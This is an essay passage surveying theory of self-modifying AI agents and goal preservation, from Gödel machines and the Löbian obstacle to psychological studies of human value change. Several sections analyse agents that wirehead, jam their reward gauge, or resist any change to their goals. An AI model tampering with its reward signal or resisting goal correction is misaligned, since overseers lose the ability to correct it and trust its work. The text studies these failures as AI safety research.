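A harmless rewrite can still change the written goal. If the factory agent somehow knew that it would keep working after installing the new function, the realistic formula would give 10 for both options, and the agent might install it. The theorem protects only the agent's behavior in situations that actually arise, so it permits a successor that would behave terribly in a situation the agent will never reach.

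The theorem also assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which means that neither the utility function nor the environment's responses depend directly on the agent's rewrites. This assumption excludes Häggström's ultimatum, visible promises, brain scanners, and Omohundro's system whose goal is for its stored utility function to equal zero, so the theorem doesn't contradict them.

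A realistic agent in this model also has little reason to rewrite itself. It already picks the best action in every situation, so no rewrite could make it better, and Everitt and colleagues show that one of its best policies is never to modify itself. Engineers are interested in self-modification mainly because real machines, unlike this agent, are slow and make mistakes.

Goal preservation makes a mistaken goal hard to correct, and it can also interfere with learning. Some designers plan to have an agent learn its goal by gradually replacing its utility function. A realistic agent built this way has an incentive to stop learning, because each replacement is worse according to its current function. It may also delete a routine that makes it occasionally try random actions, if the routine lowers its expected score, even though without such experiments it could keep false beliefs about the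 world.

An agent can learn and still preserve its goals if the learning takes place inside a fixed utility function. In one such design, by Dewey, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives more weight to some of them as observations come in. Its behaviour can change a lot, but it changes by a rule the agent had from the start.

### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an earlier design that lets a flawed machine improve itself under much stricter conditions. The machine may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and whatever its designers assume about the environment.

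The proof searcher looks for a theorem of the form

u(run the rewrite now) > u(leave the code alone and keep searching)

where u is the expected utility by the machine's present utility function. When the machine finds such a theorem about a particular rewrite, it runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well. Keeping the old code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine won't seize a small improvement if it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is the best choice in this sense, as long as the axioms are consistent.

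The proofs needn't be as hard as this sounds, because the machine only has to show which side is larger, without calculating either. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes.

Schmidhuber lets the machine change its utility function too, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. To install the new goal in the factory example, the machine would have to prove that 1 is greater than 10. No such proof exists if its axioms are consistent and describe its situation correctly.

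Because of this caution, the machine has to reject every improvement that it can't prove is one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't remove the problem. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty when the machine tries to prove things about a successor that also relies on proofs. The much later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of requiring proofs.

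In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent never modifies itself if it picks an action and a next policy together at every step and changes its policy only for a strict improvement (Proposition 4). He assumed that the discount factor is constant and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. If the agent did modify itself, the new policy would have to do strictly better than the old one after some observation. But the old policy would itself pick the best available pair of action and next policy at that point, so nothing could do strictly better. Hibbard saw this result as agreeing with Schmidhuber.

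Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. In the factory example, the ignorant agent gets 10 whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it keeps the goal only because of the rule against changing without a strict gain. It would install the new function for a bonus of a hundredth of a point. Such a bonus breaks the model's assumptions, since the reward would depend on the rewrite, but a realistic agent would turn it down, because rewriting would still get it only 1.01, far less than the 10 it gets by keeping its goal.

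Hibbard argues that his proposition still allows an agent to improve its predictions, because the agent learns a better model of its environment by looking back over its history but judges a change of utility function by looking forward. Vassend had pointed out that decision theory gives no reason why an agent should revise its beliefs in response to evidence but not its desires. Hibbard's framework doesn't provide one either, because it treats the two differently from the start.

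### Wireheading with an unchanged goal

An agent can keep its utility function and still stop doing anything its makers wanted. The chess robot that increased its recorded number of wins instead of playing was an example of wireheading. The name comes from experiments by Olds and Milner in the 1950s, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

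*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives artificial agents a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world and changes what the agent observes. The agent programs the box as part of each action, so it can show itself any observation, including the highest possible reward.

Hibbard sets out Ring and Orseau's argument for an agent that maximizes reward. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward, less than 1, that it expects to earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box would provide a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore certain to be worth more to the agent once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects to earn 0.6 honestly will use the box once it is more than about 71% sure that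 the box exists, and it can become arbitrarily sure by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally.

Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent. Three fail when given the box: those that seek reward, try to reach a goal they recognize by their observations, or try to predict their next observation correctly. The fourth, which seeks knowledge, behaves as intended because it values observations it didn't expect, and it learns little from a box that shows it what it chose to see.

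Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent acts exactly as if its only task were to keep its code intact. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, so an observer might easily mistake it for a machine devoted to the purpose its makers gave it.

The theorem about realistic agents offers no protection here, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They use the word "wireheading" only for tampering with incoming reward or evidence, and treat a hedonistic rewrite as something else. Suppose the factory agent's utility function scores the number on an output gauge, which shows 1 after each step of work, and the agent finds a way to jam the gauge at 10. Its present utility function values honest work at 10 in total and jamming the gauge at 100, so a realistic agent jams the gauge.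 The agent still has the same goal, and under that goal it has good reason to guard both its code and the jammed gauge.

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first learns the model, then looks in it for whatever its designers specified. In one of his examples, a switch that the agent can observe holds its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point for each step on which it correctly predicts the switch's position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

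Hibbard shows this with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that this motive disappears once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world, because it gains nothing from further observation. The designers' specification may also fail to match anything in the model the agent learns, which is de Blanc's problem of a goal that loses its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes.

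### Agents that make small mistakes

A realistic agent that always picks the best action keeps its goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the goal of an agent that picks only nearly the best action can change a great deal.

They study an agent that may fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to a small amount, ε. The trouble comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts only as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the first step, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε now also tolerates a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ later. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss at step t, compared with going back to the original policy, can be as large as about

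min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

and no larger. The second term is all the utility there is to lose.

In the factory, where work is worth 1 a step and γ is 0.9, the agent can get at most 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that, the agent's successor may be doing worse than the original by about 0.29 after 10 steps of possible rewriting, 0.82 after 20, and 2.4 after 30. After 44 steps, the successor may be achieving nothing.

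Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does this. The first program works for one step and installs a second program, which works for one step and installs a third. With the numbers above, this continues through the 44th program, and every program after that idles. Idling forever from that point lowers the value measured at the first step by only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. This is within the permitted error, so the first program counts as nearly optimal.

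That loss is trivial by the agent's initial standard, but it is a problem for designers who cared about the distant future and used a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable.

A fixed program could follow the same schedule, working for 44 steps and then stopping. Tětek and colleagues compare their agent with one that stays within ε of the best in every situation it could reach. An agent that meets this standard at the start will keep meeting it if it can't change how it decides. If it can, it may install a successor that falls short, which causes the growing loss.

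Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. In the factory example, an agent that optimizes perfectly loses at most 0.2 out of 10 if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, and at most about 1.7 if instead its probabilities are off by up to one percentage point at each step. Using the wrong discount factor also causes a loss. None of these losses grows as the agent rewrites itself, because it judges every rewrite by the same slightly wrong knowledge and rejects any that looks worse. For the same reason, it keeps a slightly wrong goal as firmly as it would keep the right one.

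These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decay this way. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody can step in to correct it. They bound only the size of the error, whereas a real machine's errors might be random and partly cancel out. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

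Like Everitt and colleagues, they treat self-modification as a special kind of action, separate from acting on the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops that separation and describes an agent that the environment computes and can modify. This is closer to a real computer. But Tětek and colleagues point out that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may be impossible to define which events are self-modifications.

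### Which kind of agent a machine is

In these models, whether an agent preserves its goals depends on the formula it uses to value its future. An engineer who writes a planner can read that formula in the code and see which theorem applies, as long as the other assumptions hold.

Nobody writes any of the three formulas into a trained neural network. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to maximize its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, creates an incentive for hedonistic rewrites. But they note that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms don't modify themselves in their sense. The algorithm's behaviour changes as it learns from experience, but its learning rule stays fixed. Neither remark establishes how a trained network would value a rewrite of its own goal.

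The factory example suggests why training might not settle whether an agent is hedonistic, ignorant or realistic. When no rewrite is available, all three formulas give the same value, 10, and lead the agent to do the same work. Everitt and colleagues' model likewise reduces to an ordinary agent if the only utility function it can pick is the one it already has. A network that has never had the chance to change its goal could therefore earn the same rewards in training whichever type it would turn out to be. To learn which type it resembles, its designers would have to offer it a rewrite or find out how it represents its own future, and it might not resemble any of them consistently.

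## Whether an agent can prove that its successor keeps its goals

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its goal by foreseeing what each possible successor would do. A mathematical model can include that foresight, but an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself can't have it. If it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, according to *New report* (2015), the announcement of the paper *Vingean Reflection* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). So the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, much as a programmer can be confident that her chess program will beat her without knowing which moves it will make.

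Ordinary confidence may not be enough if the agent rewrites itself often. The factory program had good reason to install software with a 1% chance of turning it into a thumbtack maker. If it installs 100 such upgrades, with independent risks, the chance that it still has its goal after all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof that every successor will act well would remove this accumulating risk.

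### An agent that acts only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building other agents very like themselves, with similar goals. They call these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent of this kind. It has a safe default action, the fallback, and a clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, which looks for something better. With each suggested action a, the suggester must supply a formal proof that

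EU(a) ≥ EU(fallback)

If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback, which in the factory might be to run the machines as they are now. The factory would still be safe even if the suggester were full of bugs, because a bad suggestion wouldn't come with a valid proof.

Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the whole program with a faster one of the same design. The new program has the same utility function, uses the same rules of proof, and has a fallback at least as good as the old one. The agent can confirm all this before it agrees, so it knows that the written goal will stay the same. But it still has to prove that the new program will *act* well by that goal. The argument looks easy:

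1. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If it takes its fallback, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
3. If it has proved that another action is at least as good, then that action really is at least as good.
4. So the successor always does at least as well as its fallback, which is at least as good as the agent's own.

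The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code, and the second is trivial. The third assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. A mathematician would accept this for standard axioms, but an agent that reasons with the same axioms can't prove it.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be the system of axioms and rules that the agent uses, and write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ". Let □φ be the statement that a proof of φ exists in T. T can express □φ because proofs are strings of symbols, which mathematicians can encode as numbers. The third step of the argument needs

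T ⊢ □φ → φ

for every statement φ about how one of the successor's actions compares with its fallback. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about any such system that includes enough arithmetic:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

In plain words, a system can prove that "a proof of φ would guarantee φ" only if it can already prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

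- If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and φ follows from the two together. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □S → □φ.
- Combining this with the supposition gives T ⊢ □S → φ.
- That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S. It therefore also proves □S, and then φ.

The factory program can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is good only if it can already prove this itself. It would have to do all the successor's reasoning in advance, which it was trying to avoid. To trust the successor about every possible action, it would have to prove that every action, including burning down the factory, is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

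The simplest case is the statement 0 = 1. Proving □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to proving that T is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. If an engineer adds the missing assumption as an axiom, T becomes inconsistent and proves every statement, so the agent would approve any action.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent. Fallenstein and Soares show that it also affects the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. The machine can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, it could prove anything, and might happen to "prove" that the best possible action is best. It therefore can't show that any rewrite would be strictly better than staying as it is.

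An agent stopped by the obstacle doesn't lose its goal, because it keeps its old code or its fallback. But it can't improve itself.

### The danger of too much trust

Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what can go wrong if an agent does trust its later reasoning. The agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will eventually get pressed. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent decides it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

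They call this the procrastination paradox. The reasoning relies only on the agent's trust in its later self, not on the details of formal logic. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses standard axioms from completing the argument, so it presses the button. A good remedy for the obstacle therefore has to give the agent enough trust to approve safe successors, but not so much that it puts off its task forever.

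### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is for each generation to use a slightly weaker system than the last. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't approve another. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone this. Proving that all these systems are consistent also requires an assumption beyond ZFC.

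Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable, so an agent can rewrite itself indefinitely. This works only for statements that a condition holds at every time step, and a computer must be able to check the condition at any given step. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "the button will eventually be pressed" does not, because no finite wait could show it to be false.

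Fallenstein and Soares fit comparisons of utility into this form by discounting the future. Suppose a plan can earn up to one point per step and the discount factor is 0.9. No plan can then earn more than 10 points in total. If a new plan earns 4 points in its first 10 steps, the remaining steps can add at most about 3.5, for a total of about 7.5. If the fallback earns 8 points in its first 20 steps, the new plan is definitely worse. Whenever a new plan is worse than the fallback, some finite calculation of this kind will show this, if a computer can calculate the expected score at each step.

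The online note *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes a different test, in which a program X accepts a successor Y if X can prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. An exact copy passes, since it can't lose sooner than the original. X is built so that it can't lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps.

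The argument that X never loses still assumes that X's axioms prove only true statements. Someone outside the system may believe that, but X can't prove it. The argument also requires "losing" to be an event at a definite step, so a factory program that makes slightly fewer paperclips each year might never lose in this sense.

### Trust without certainty

Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. That removes the obstacle in its original form, but doesn't show that such agents will trust their successors wisely. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to try to avoid the obstacle, had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

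*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to rewrite itself. The paper defines trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another, relative to a set of possible modifications, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

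An agent may want to rewrite itself even when its goal is secure. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying just loses $10. An agent that decides using its latest information will refuse, so before the flip it has a reason to change how it decides, while keeping the same goal of making money.

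Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Such an agent pays the $10 without rewriting itself. Their first theorem is about a version that chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. They assume that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, which excludes captors who read source code. For every policy that includes a rewrite, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

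They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent decides everything at once and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. Powerful agents couldn't realistically work this way.

Their second theorem is about an agent that makes each choice separately, so its choices can conflict. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of green is 0.2 × $10 = $2. It may then choose red both times and get $5, when it could have got $10 by rewriting itself to always choose green.

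The second theorem assumes that the agent doesn't fall into traps like this. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then try assumptions that require more realistic reasoning about later decisions. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

### Agents that don't prove anything

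The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop current language-model agents from editing their instructions or code, because they don't first prove that their successors will act well. The obstacle also doesn't tell us whether these agents will keep their goals. MIRI concedes in its announcement that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares call their own assumption unrealistic.

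They defend it as a starting point for two reasons. First, formal logic is well suited to reasoning about source code, though not about the physical world, and an agent that needed very high confidence in a successor might well use it. Second, they expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs. The failure of Christiano and colleagues' system supports this, but it is only one case. People, meanwhile, rely on their future judgment every day without proof that they will reason consistently. It is unclear whether that kind of trust would survive thousands of thorough rewrites, since people have never had to rely on it for that.

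An engineer could still use proofs more modestly, to check individual modifications. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs accept only modifications that carry proofs, and argues that advances in verification and language models make the idea worth revisiting. An upgrade to the factory program might come with a proof that it leaves the utility function unchanged. If the part that checks these proofs never changes, its designers can vouch for it from outside, and the program needn't prove its own reasoning sound. But the program then can't improve its checker, and the designers have to keep it from bypassing the check.

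### Whether it has to be the same agent

If no upgrade can change the checker, an observer also has a reason to call the program the same one after each upgrade. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that modification always depends on something fixed, because otherwise nothing distinguishes a modified system from a replacement. For ordinary software, people supply the fixed reference, for example by keeping records of each version. Perrier uses the philosopher Jacques Derrida's word "supplement" for whatever stays fixed. If a system could modify everything, including its means of recognizing itself, whether it was still the same system would depend on a frame, meaning someone's choice of what to treat as fixed.

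In Perrier's mathematics, a system's state is a list of numbers, and an update U turns one list into another. An operation D labels the system's parts, and R is the system's representation of itself, built up from D. A projector Π picks out whatever someone treats as making the system the one it is. The update preserves this if

UΠ = ΠU

which means that updating and then picking out gives the same result as picking out and then updating. If some projector, other than the trivial ones that pick out everything or nothing, passes this test with U, D and R, the system has unconditional identity. If none does, its identity is relative to a frame.

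Suppose a program's state is (3, 1), where a paperclip is worth 3 to it and a thumbtack is worth 1. Let D label the two numbers by multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 2, and let R equal D. An update swaps the numbers in the state, giving (1, 3).

- If we identify the program by its first number, picking out and then swapping gives (0, 3), while swapping and then picking out gives (1, 0). The update doesn't preserve it.
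- If we identify the program by the average of its numbers, both orders give (2, 2), so the update preserves it. But D doesn't, because averaging and then labelling gives (2, 4), while labelling and then averaging gives (2.5, 2.5).

No projector passes every test here, so whether this is still the same program depends on what we choose to track. Perrier shows that an update that disturbs the labels in this way usually also disturbs the self-representation built from them. He thinks this would happen to a superintelligence that could modify every part of itself, and that existing self-modifying systems can't do so because they leave something fixed.

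Perrier sees the Löbian obstacle as a closely related pattern, but the obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy. In that case the update preserves every projector, yet the agent still can't prove that its successor will act well, so uncertainty about identity can't cause the obstacle.

Identity in Perrier's sense is also neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the same goal. If the program starts at (2, 2), swapping the numbers leaves its goal unchanged, although the program has no unconditional identity under that update. A different update reverses the sign of the first number, turning (3, 1) into (−3, 1). The first number passes every test, so the program has unconditional identity, but it now tries to prevent paperclips. The test checks only that the update keeps the first number separate from the second, and allows any change to the first number's value.

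An agent choosing a successor usually doesn't need to decide whether the successor would be the same agent as itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes agents that are part of the world they act on and have to reason about themselves as they would about any other physical thing. If such an agent wants paperclips, it can compare the expected number of paperclips in the same way whether it is considering installing an upgrade or handing its factory to a newly bought machine. Demski and colleagues also apply their definition of trust to separate agents, such as a person deciding whether to rely on an AI.

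An agent's identity matters if its goal refers to the agent itself. Suppose a chess program's goal is to win next year's tournament itself, not just for some good program to win. It can enter a redesigned version that runs on its present computer, or an exact copy of its old code on another computer. It will prefer the redesigned version if it identifies itself by its hardware, and the copy if it identifies itself by its code. The goal may not specify whether hardware or code counts, so the program could have trouble choosing even if it could predict every game.

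The paperclip goal doesn't have this problem. The factory's owner can keep a copy of the original utility function and use it to score whatever is running the factory ten years later, without having to decide whether it is still the same program.

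## Evidence from people who change their values

People are the only general intelligences that anyone has observed over a whole lifetime, so both sides of the dispute about machines cite them as evidence. Müller and Cannon call it an empirical fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. This often happens, they say, when two goals conflict and a person has to decide which matters more. Some critics reply that people revise only their instrumental goals, while their final goal stays the same. Others say that people never had a single final goal, only many desires whose strengths vary.

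### What would count as a changed final goal

A lawyer might spend twenty years trying to get rich, then give up her practice to work in a hospice. She may have come to care about dying patients for their own sake, which would be a new final goal. Or she may have wanted to be happy all along and found that money didn't help. Or she may always have cared somewhat about money, praise, kindness and a quiet life, and one bad winter at the firm changed which of them mattered most to her.

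These accounts predict different behaviour. If the hospice is only a means to happiness, she should leave once she finds that she was happier as a lawyer. If she cares about the patients themselves, she has a reason to stay even if she was happier before. If she has no settled ranking of aims, her choices should vary with her mood and with how people phrase the question, even within a single month. In that case, she would have had no fixed goal to change.

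A hypothetical choice can test whether she cares about the patients or only wants to feel that she helped them. She can either save the hospice but wrongly believe it closed, or let it close but wrongly believe it survived. If she wants only the feeling, she will let it close.

If she saves the hospice, a critic can still say that she was pursuing happiness, because the guilt of choosing otherwise would have made her even unhappier at the moment of choice. That may be true of some people. But if every possible choice counts as a pursuit of happiness, "happiness" is just another U*, the utility function that fits whatever an agent does.

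An instrumental goal that persists after its original purpose is gone is harder for the critics to explain. A man takes up running to lose weight, stops caring about his weight, and goes on running for years. If he would continue even without any benefit to his health, mood or friendships, he now values running for its own sake. This seems fairly ordinary. He never compared a life with this goal to a life without it, so the finality argument doesn't apply to him.

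The critics are probably right that people have no single final goal, in the sense of one rule that ranks every possible outcome. People pursue many things for their own sake and often can't say how much of one they would give up for another. If so, they are poor evidence for either side of the finality argument, which concerns agents that do have such a rule.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, described conflicting desires more exactly. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants to stay off it. He wants the desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him to act, and Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. A creature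 that has no such volitions, and doesn't care which of its desires it acts on, is a "wanton".

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so as to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug.

Suppose the unwilling addict can have a treatment that permanently removes his craving. He would refuse it if he judged only by the craving, and accept it if he judged by what he endorses. Under the finality argument, he should judge by his final goal, but the argument doesn't establish which of these standards that is. If his final goal is whatever he endorses on reflection, the treatment preserves it. If it is whatever his behaviour has been directed at, he changes it on purpose by accepting the treatment. Some of the disagreement about whether people revise their final goals comes from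 this ambiguity.

A plain chess program is a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. An engineer could give a machine a second-order desire, as in Bostrom's example of an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. But the machine might keep that desire as firmly as the chess program keeps its goal of winning. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are only more desires, and that it isn't clear why they should have special authority. They don't seem especially permanent in people either. Someone who spent his youth wishing he were more devout may later stop wishing it.

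### Becoming a vampire

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers a choice in which the person, unlike the addict, doesn't know what their new life would be like. In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you that they love their new lives, but that you can't understand what it is like until you become one.

Paul sees two difficulties in deciding whether to become a vampire. You can't work out how much you would value being one, because you don't know what the experience is like. Becoming one would also change what you care about, so a life that repels you now might delight you afterwards. Judging by your present values alone ignores the values of the person who will have to live that life, but if you judge only by the vampire's, you could justify almost any change by the values it produces. Paul thinks people face a similar choice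 when they decide whether to have a first child. She suggests that they can decide based on whether they want to discover what the new life and their new preferences would be like.

Müller and Cannon mention the vampire as an example of how people can contemplate a completely different set of goals. The choice would be easier for the factory program from earlier sections. It only has to estimate how many paperclips a thumbtack maker would produce, so it doesn't need to know what being one is like. Paul's difficulties arise for agents that care how their lives will feel to them, or that think their future values should influence what they choose now.

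Pettigrew replies to Paul in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose that you rate staying human at 6, now and in the future, and rate life as a vampire at 2, but that as a vampire you would rate it at 9. Ignore your past selves, and let w be the weight on your present self. Then staying human scores 6, and becoming a vampire scores

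2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

With equal weights, becoming a vampire scores 5.5, so you stay human. Becoming a vampire is the better choice if your present self's weight is below 3/7, or about 43%. The calculation makes sense only if both selves' numbers are on the same scale, a problem Pettigrew discusses at length. He has also argued elsewhere that you can make a decision without knowing what an experience is like, because you can assign probabilities to how much you would like it.

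His proposal resembles a compromise between two of the agents that Everitt and colleagues modelled. If you give all the weight to your present self, you judge every change by your present values, as their realistic agent does. If you give it all to your future self, you would accept any pill that made you delighted with whatever happened next, much like their hedonistic agent.

A defender of the finality argument could say that the weighted average was your real utility function all along. That is reasonable if you fix the weights beforehand, because anyone who knew the weights and how the selves would rate each life could predict your choice. But this fixed goal would let you give up almost everything you care about now, which is what many opponents of the finality argument meant by changing one's goal.

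### How stable people's values are

Psychologists study values by asking people how important various aims are to them. Many use a scheme by Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten kinds of value in a circle, with conflicting ones on opposite sides. People who care a lot about security, for example, tend to care less about excitement.

Until recently, few long studies followed the same adults. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that most of the evidence comes from comparing people of different ages at one time, which can't separate the effects of growing older from those of growing up in a different period.

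*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys from 2008 to 2020. The study measured how consistently people ranked relative to one another on each value. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean a person's first answer didn't help predict their last. The average correlation over the twelve years was 0.44.

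Much of the apparent change over the twelve years is probably short-lived or comes from the imprecision of the questionnaire. The correlation was 0.44 over the whole period, but it was already down to 0.53 after one year and was still about 0.53 between surveys three years apart. If people's values had been drifting steadily, it should have fallen much further between one year and twelve. If we assume that almost nobody's values really changed in the first year, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough corrected correlation of 0.83 for the whole period.

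The youngest group, whose average age was 21 at the start, changed most. These people came to care more about independence, security, the welfare of everyone and helping those close to them, and less about excitement and social recognition. The importance of pleasure, achievement and conformity didn't change over time in any generation. Younger generations cared more about pleasure than older ones, so someone looking at a single survey could easily have concluded, wrongly, that people lose interest in it as they age. The youngest group had only 106 members, though, and Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who began.

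If people have anything like final goals, these are more likely to be among the values they rank highest. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found that such values are usually the most stable. It surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, asking them to pick the most and least important values from sets of five. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55, but it was 0.77 near the 80th percentile of importance. For valuing power through money and possessions, the correlation was 0.92 near the 80th percentile and 0.25 near the 20th.

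The pattern held for 17 of the 20 values. Kindness and security were the main exceptions, perhaps because social pressure leads people to act on these values whatever their own priorities are. People might answer carelessly about values that don't matter to them, which would make those values look unstable. Lake and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because stability usually fell gradually as importance fell, instead of dropping sharply below the top few values.

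None of this establishes whether anyone's final goal changed. A woman who rates security higher at 33 than she did at 21 may have new values, or she may have the same values and need more security because she now has a baby and a mortgage. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask why security matters to her and what she would do if that reason disappeared.

### Whether people see the change coming

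Unlike Gandhi with his pill, people who can't foresee how their values will change have little chance to protect them. Letting their values drift therefore doesn't show that they would have accepted the result.

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson concluded that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 through a television show's website and asked them to rate ten of Schwartz's values. Some also rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with those that 40-year-olds remembered.

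The predicted changes were smaller than the remembered ones. The gap was largest among young people but persisted among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people may find it unpleasant to imagine losing values they consider admirable, or may assume that a change won't happen because it is hard to imagine.

But Quoidbach and colleagues didn't follow anyone for ten years, so their participants might have remembered too much change instead of predicting too little, as Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. They could partly answer this for personality, because a separate study had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. The similarity between those two tests was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In their own sample, the similarity was 0.51 between current and remembered personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality,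 which suggests that the memories were about right. They had no such check for values.

People can misremember what they used to want. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* reports that, over 13 years, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but thought they had come to care less.

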